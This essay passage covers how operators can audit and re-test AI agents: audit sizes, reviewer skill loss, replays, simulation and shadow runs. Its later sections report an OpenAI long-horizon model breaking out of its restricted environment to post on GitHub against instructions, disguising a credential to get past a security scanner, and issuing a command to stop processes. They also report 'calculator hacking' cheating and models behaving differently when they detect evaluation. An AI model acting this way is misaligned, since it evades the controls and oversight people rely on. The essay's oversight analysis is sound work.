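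Honest users also adapt. Programmers who trust an agent may give it longer and harder tasks, so its record on their early requests becomes less relevant. Only evidence collected after the change, such as a continuing random audit or the carrier's tracking data, can reveal these effects.

### Reviewers out of practice

When software takes over most of a task, the people who check it do less of the work themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of doctors who began routinely using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations without the AI, the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% before it was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared the two periods, so something else may have caused the drop.

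Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting loss of skill when 13 doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. In those three periods, the six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations. They point out that the doctors in the earlier study were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, so the loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. But with only six experienced doctors, the trial could have missed a substantial loss. By a rough calculation from its 95% interval, the data are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in the earlier study.

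If reviewers lost skill, their measured catch rate would no longer be reliable, and neither would any error count that depends on them. Suppose the shop's auditors used to notice every wrong draft but now notice 70%. The assistant would seem to make 30% fewer errors even if it hadn't improved. And if 8% of released lost-parcel drafts became wrong, the chance that an audit of 230 would find the 12 errors needed to restore review would fall from 96% to about 64%. Planted errors can reveal the decline in skill, and deciding audited requests from scratch gives reviewers some practice.

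### Models change faster than evidence accumulates

At 230 audits a month, the shop needs 13 months to collect the 3,000 error-free lost-parcel drafts that would rule out an error rate above 0.1%. Few models lead for that long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the research organisation Epoch AI found that the lead on its index of model capabilities had changed hands 17 times since February 2024. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, enough time for the shop to audit about 370 drafts.

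An operator doesn't have to switch models every time a new one takes the lead, and can often keep a tested version until the supplier withdraws it. But new versions of the same product can arrive just as quickly as new leaders. Yu and colleagues note that Google released four versions of Gemini Flash, from 3.5 to 3.8, within three and a half months in 2026.

How much this matters depends on how serious a mistake would be. The shop needs only 36 clean drafts to rule out an error rate above 8%. That takes about five days, so it can test every new version from scratch. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 clean drafts, or about 40 days, which barely fits into seven weeks. For the 0.1% standard, the model will probably be replaced before the evidence is complete.

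### Replaying stored cases

The easiest way to test a new version is to run it on old cases whose right answers are known. The shop gets 2,400 of these each month, 2,000 from escalations and 400 from the audit. It needs new reviews only when the new version reaches a decision that reviewers haven't already judged.

Replaying only the escalated cases would mislead the shop, because they are the ones on which the old version had low confidence. Suppose the new version makes 200 fewer errors on those 2,000 requests but gets 3% of the released drafts wrong that the old version got right, or about 235 a month. Replaying the queue would show the improvement but none of those 235 new errors. The replay should therefore include the audited drafts. About 12 of them would change from right to wrong, and each would represent 20 released drafts.

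Williams and colleagues tested a similar method on a much larger scale. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. When the real rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay had predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test built from prompts that had caused trouble before. Those figures cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods could predict; across all 20 kinds, the replay was right 84% of the time.

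Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The largest error was for a form of cheating that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high.

To find the cause of such misses, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations on GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from its real record had to come from the test set-up. The set-up caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst forecast would still have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

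### When the agent changes what happens next

A stored case contains only the replies that followed the old version's actions. Suppose the old assistant refused the cracked-lamp claim after one photo, but the new one asks for a second photo. The customer never took one, so the replay can't show what the new version would have decided.

The problem grows with the length of the task. If a new agent takes the same action as the old one 95% of the time at each step, it has a 36% chance of following the stored path for 20 steps. Once it leaves that path, the stored tool results no longer apply. For example, if the new agent tries to create a file and searches for it two steps later, the stored folder won't contain it.

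Simulation can supply the missing replies. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents. Some language models play customers who react to what the agent writes, and others generate plausible results when the agent uses a tool. The bank can test a new agent through a whole conversation without exposing real customers to it. But no real system carries out the agent's actions, so the simulation could miss a fault that appears only when the bank's own software processes a request, such as a change of address. Simulated customers also don't learn over months what they can get away with.

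### Running the old and new versions together

The shop can have both versions draft a decision on every new request while only the old version's decisions take effect. When the versions agree, they are both right or both wrong, so reviewers can find out which version makes fewer errors by checking only the disagreements.

Suppose the versions disagree on 160 of the 8,000 requests that the old one releases, and each case has only two possible decisions. Reviewers decide all 160 for 640 euros and find the new version right in 100 and the old one right in 60. The new version would therefore make 40 fewer silent errors on the 8,000 requests. The old audit is still useful because it estimated 160 silent errors for the old version, which gives an estimate of 120 for the new one. But the new version has its own confidence scores and may release different drafts, so the shop still has to check its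 cut-off.

Two agents can't both act on the same account, so Nubank uses live A/B tests, in which some customers get the new version and others the old one. Alcobaça and colleagues first screened 29 configurations in over 16,000 simulated conversations, then tested the chosen model on real customers. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 8.82 percentage points, and customer satisfaction didn't change significantly. Like a low escalation rate, these results could mean that the agent improved or that customers didn't notice its mistakes. A random audit of both groups would help show which.

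An operator could also send the new version's riskiest cases back to the old version. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of cases and got mixed results, because returning a case discards the new version's answer even when it is correct. Overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one programming test, but two other examples showed no clear gain. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals for identifying risky cases after seeing the results, whereas an operator would have to choose them beforehand.

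### Discounting old evidence

The previous version's error rate is often a good first guess for the next one. In the GPT-5.4 test, Williams and colleagues compared their replay's predictions with a forecast of no change. The replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no more accurate on average. It did better mainly where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was more accurate in 8 of 11 such cases.

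An operator can therefore count each old case as a fraction of a new one. If the shop gives old drafts a quarter of their original weight, its 230 clean lost-parcel drafts count as about 58. It would then need about 241 clean drafts from the new version, instead of 299, to rule out an error rate above 1%.

How much weight to give the old results is a judgment, and too much can hide a new fault. If the new version got 3 of its first 36 drafts wrong, its observed error rate would be 8.3%. Adding the 58 discounted drafts would lower that to 3.2%. The shop should therefore also look at the new version's results on their own, and use the old ones only if a replay suggests that little has changed.

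Discounting earlier evidence still leaves the 0.1% standard out of reach if the model changes every seven weeks and each change cuts the value of all earlier evidence to a quarter. The record then never grows beyond the equivalent of about 490 clean drafts. To approach 3,000, each update would have to preserve nearly 88% of the evidence's value.

### Restoring review for a set period

If the shop reviewed all 4,600 lost-parcel drafts it releases each month, it could collect 3,000 verdicts in about 20 days, compared with 13 months for a 5% audit. Either method would cost 12,000 euros, but full review also stops errors before they reach customers. If the model changed every seven weeks, the shop would pay 12,000 euros each time, about 40% of the cost of reviewing every draft permanently. It would also need enough reviewers for the busy weeks.

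A short trial is enough for ordinary refunds. Under the running score that the shop can use for new task families, a new version passes after 48 correct drafts in a row, at a cost of 192 euros. The shop should draw the drafts at random over a week or two, because one day's drafts may mostly concern one carrier's delay. It should end the review after a set number of verdicts rather than on a set date, because a quiet fortnight may produce too few.

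### Short tasks are weak evidence about long ones

Suppose an agent has completed 300 ten-step tasks without a serious failure. By the rule of three, those 3,000 steps rule out only failure rates above about 0.1% per step. At that rate, a 5,000-step task would almost certainly include a failure. Even at one failure per 10,000 steps, about 39% of such tasks would include one.

This calculation assumes that long tasks fail in the same ways as short ones, and they may not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to work alone for very long periods and gave to some of its staff under monitoring. During one test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, although the test's public instructions asked for results on GitHub. After about an hour, the model found a weakness in its restricted environment and published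 the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions, so their clean records did not show what a more persistent model would do.

In another case, the model disguised a login credential to get it past a security scanner. OpenAI concluded that each step in a long task can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved, so a reviewer who approves one action at a time could miss the problem.

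OpenAI paused access to the model while it built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. That judgment may depend partly on luck, because one missed command would have tried to stop every process the model was allowed to stop, but it timed out before it ran.

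OpenAI acknowledges that the model may not repeat a bad action in a replay, both because of chance and because the copy of the environment is imperfect. A replay in which nothing goes wrong could therefore mean that the safeguards worked or that the model didn't try anything. The company restored limited access and reported on 20 July 2026 that there had been no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. It didn't publish the number or length of the sessions, so outsiders can't calculate what failure rate this rules out.

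Restarting with limited access and close monitoring was still sensible, because a small trial limits the damage while people look for failures that earlier tests didn't include. Before expanding access, an operator should count long tasks separately from short ones and record how long each task ran.

### A model that can tell it is being checked

All the remedies so far assume that the model works the same way whether or not people are checking it, but some models have behaved differently when they recognised a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated. OpenAI has since written that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

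The effect seems to depend partly on how artificial the test looks. Williams and colleagues found that models showed awareness of being evaluated about as often in replays of real conversations as in ordinary use, but much more often in traditional tests. This is a good reason to prefer replays to invented test cases, though an agent might still notice that its tools are simulated.

Operators usually infer from a clean record under review that the system will also do well without review. That inference is unsound if the model can detect when a person will check its work, and a larger record doesn't fix the problem. Random selection makes the checked and unchecked cases similar, but it doesn't ensure that the model behaves the same way on both. Records of actions approved in advance are especially weak evidence of unreviewed performance, because the agent may detect that it is waiting for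 permission.

A random audit after the fact can still reveal that a model does worse when it doesn't expect a review, because the model finished its work before anyone chose which cases to check. Suppose a model gets 1% of lost-parcel drafts wrong when it expects a review and 6% wrong when it doesn't. A trial under full review would show 1%. An audit of 230 released drafts would find about 14 errors instead of the two or three expected from the trial, and the shop would restore review. The operator can also make the trial more informative by keeping the model's instructions and tools the same before and after review ends.

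There is little evidence that models make more mistakes on routine work such as refunds when they don't expect to be checked. The concern is greater for agents with wide permissions, and auditing their work afterward offers less protection. An audit that samples 5% of actions has a 5% chance of including any given harmful action, and it finds that action only after the damage is done. Auditors may also accept work that only looks right, so they need records that the agent can't alter.
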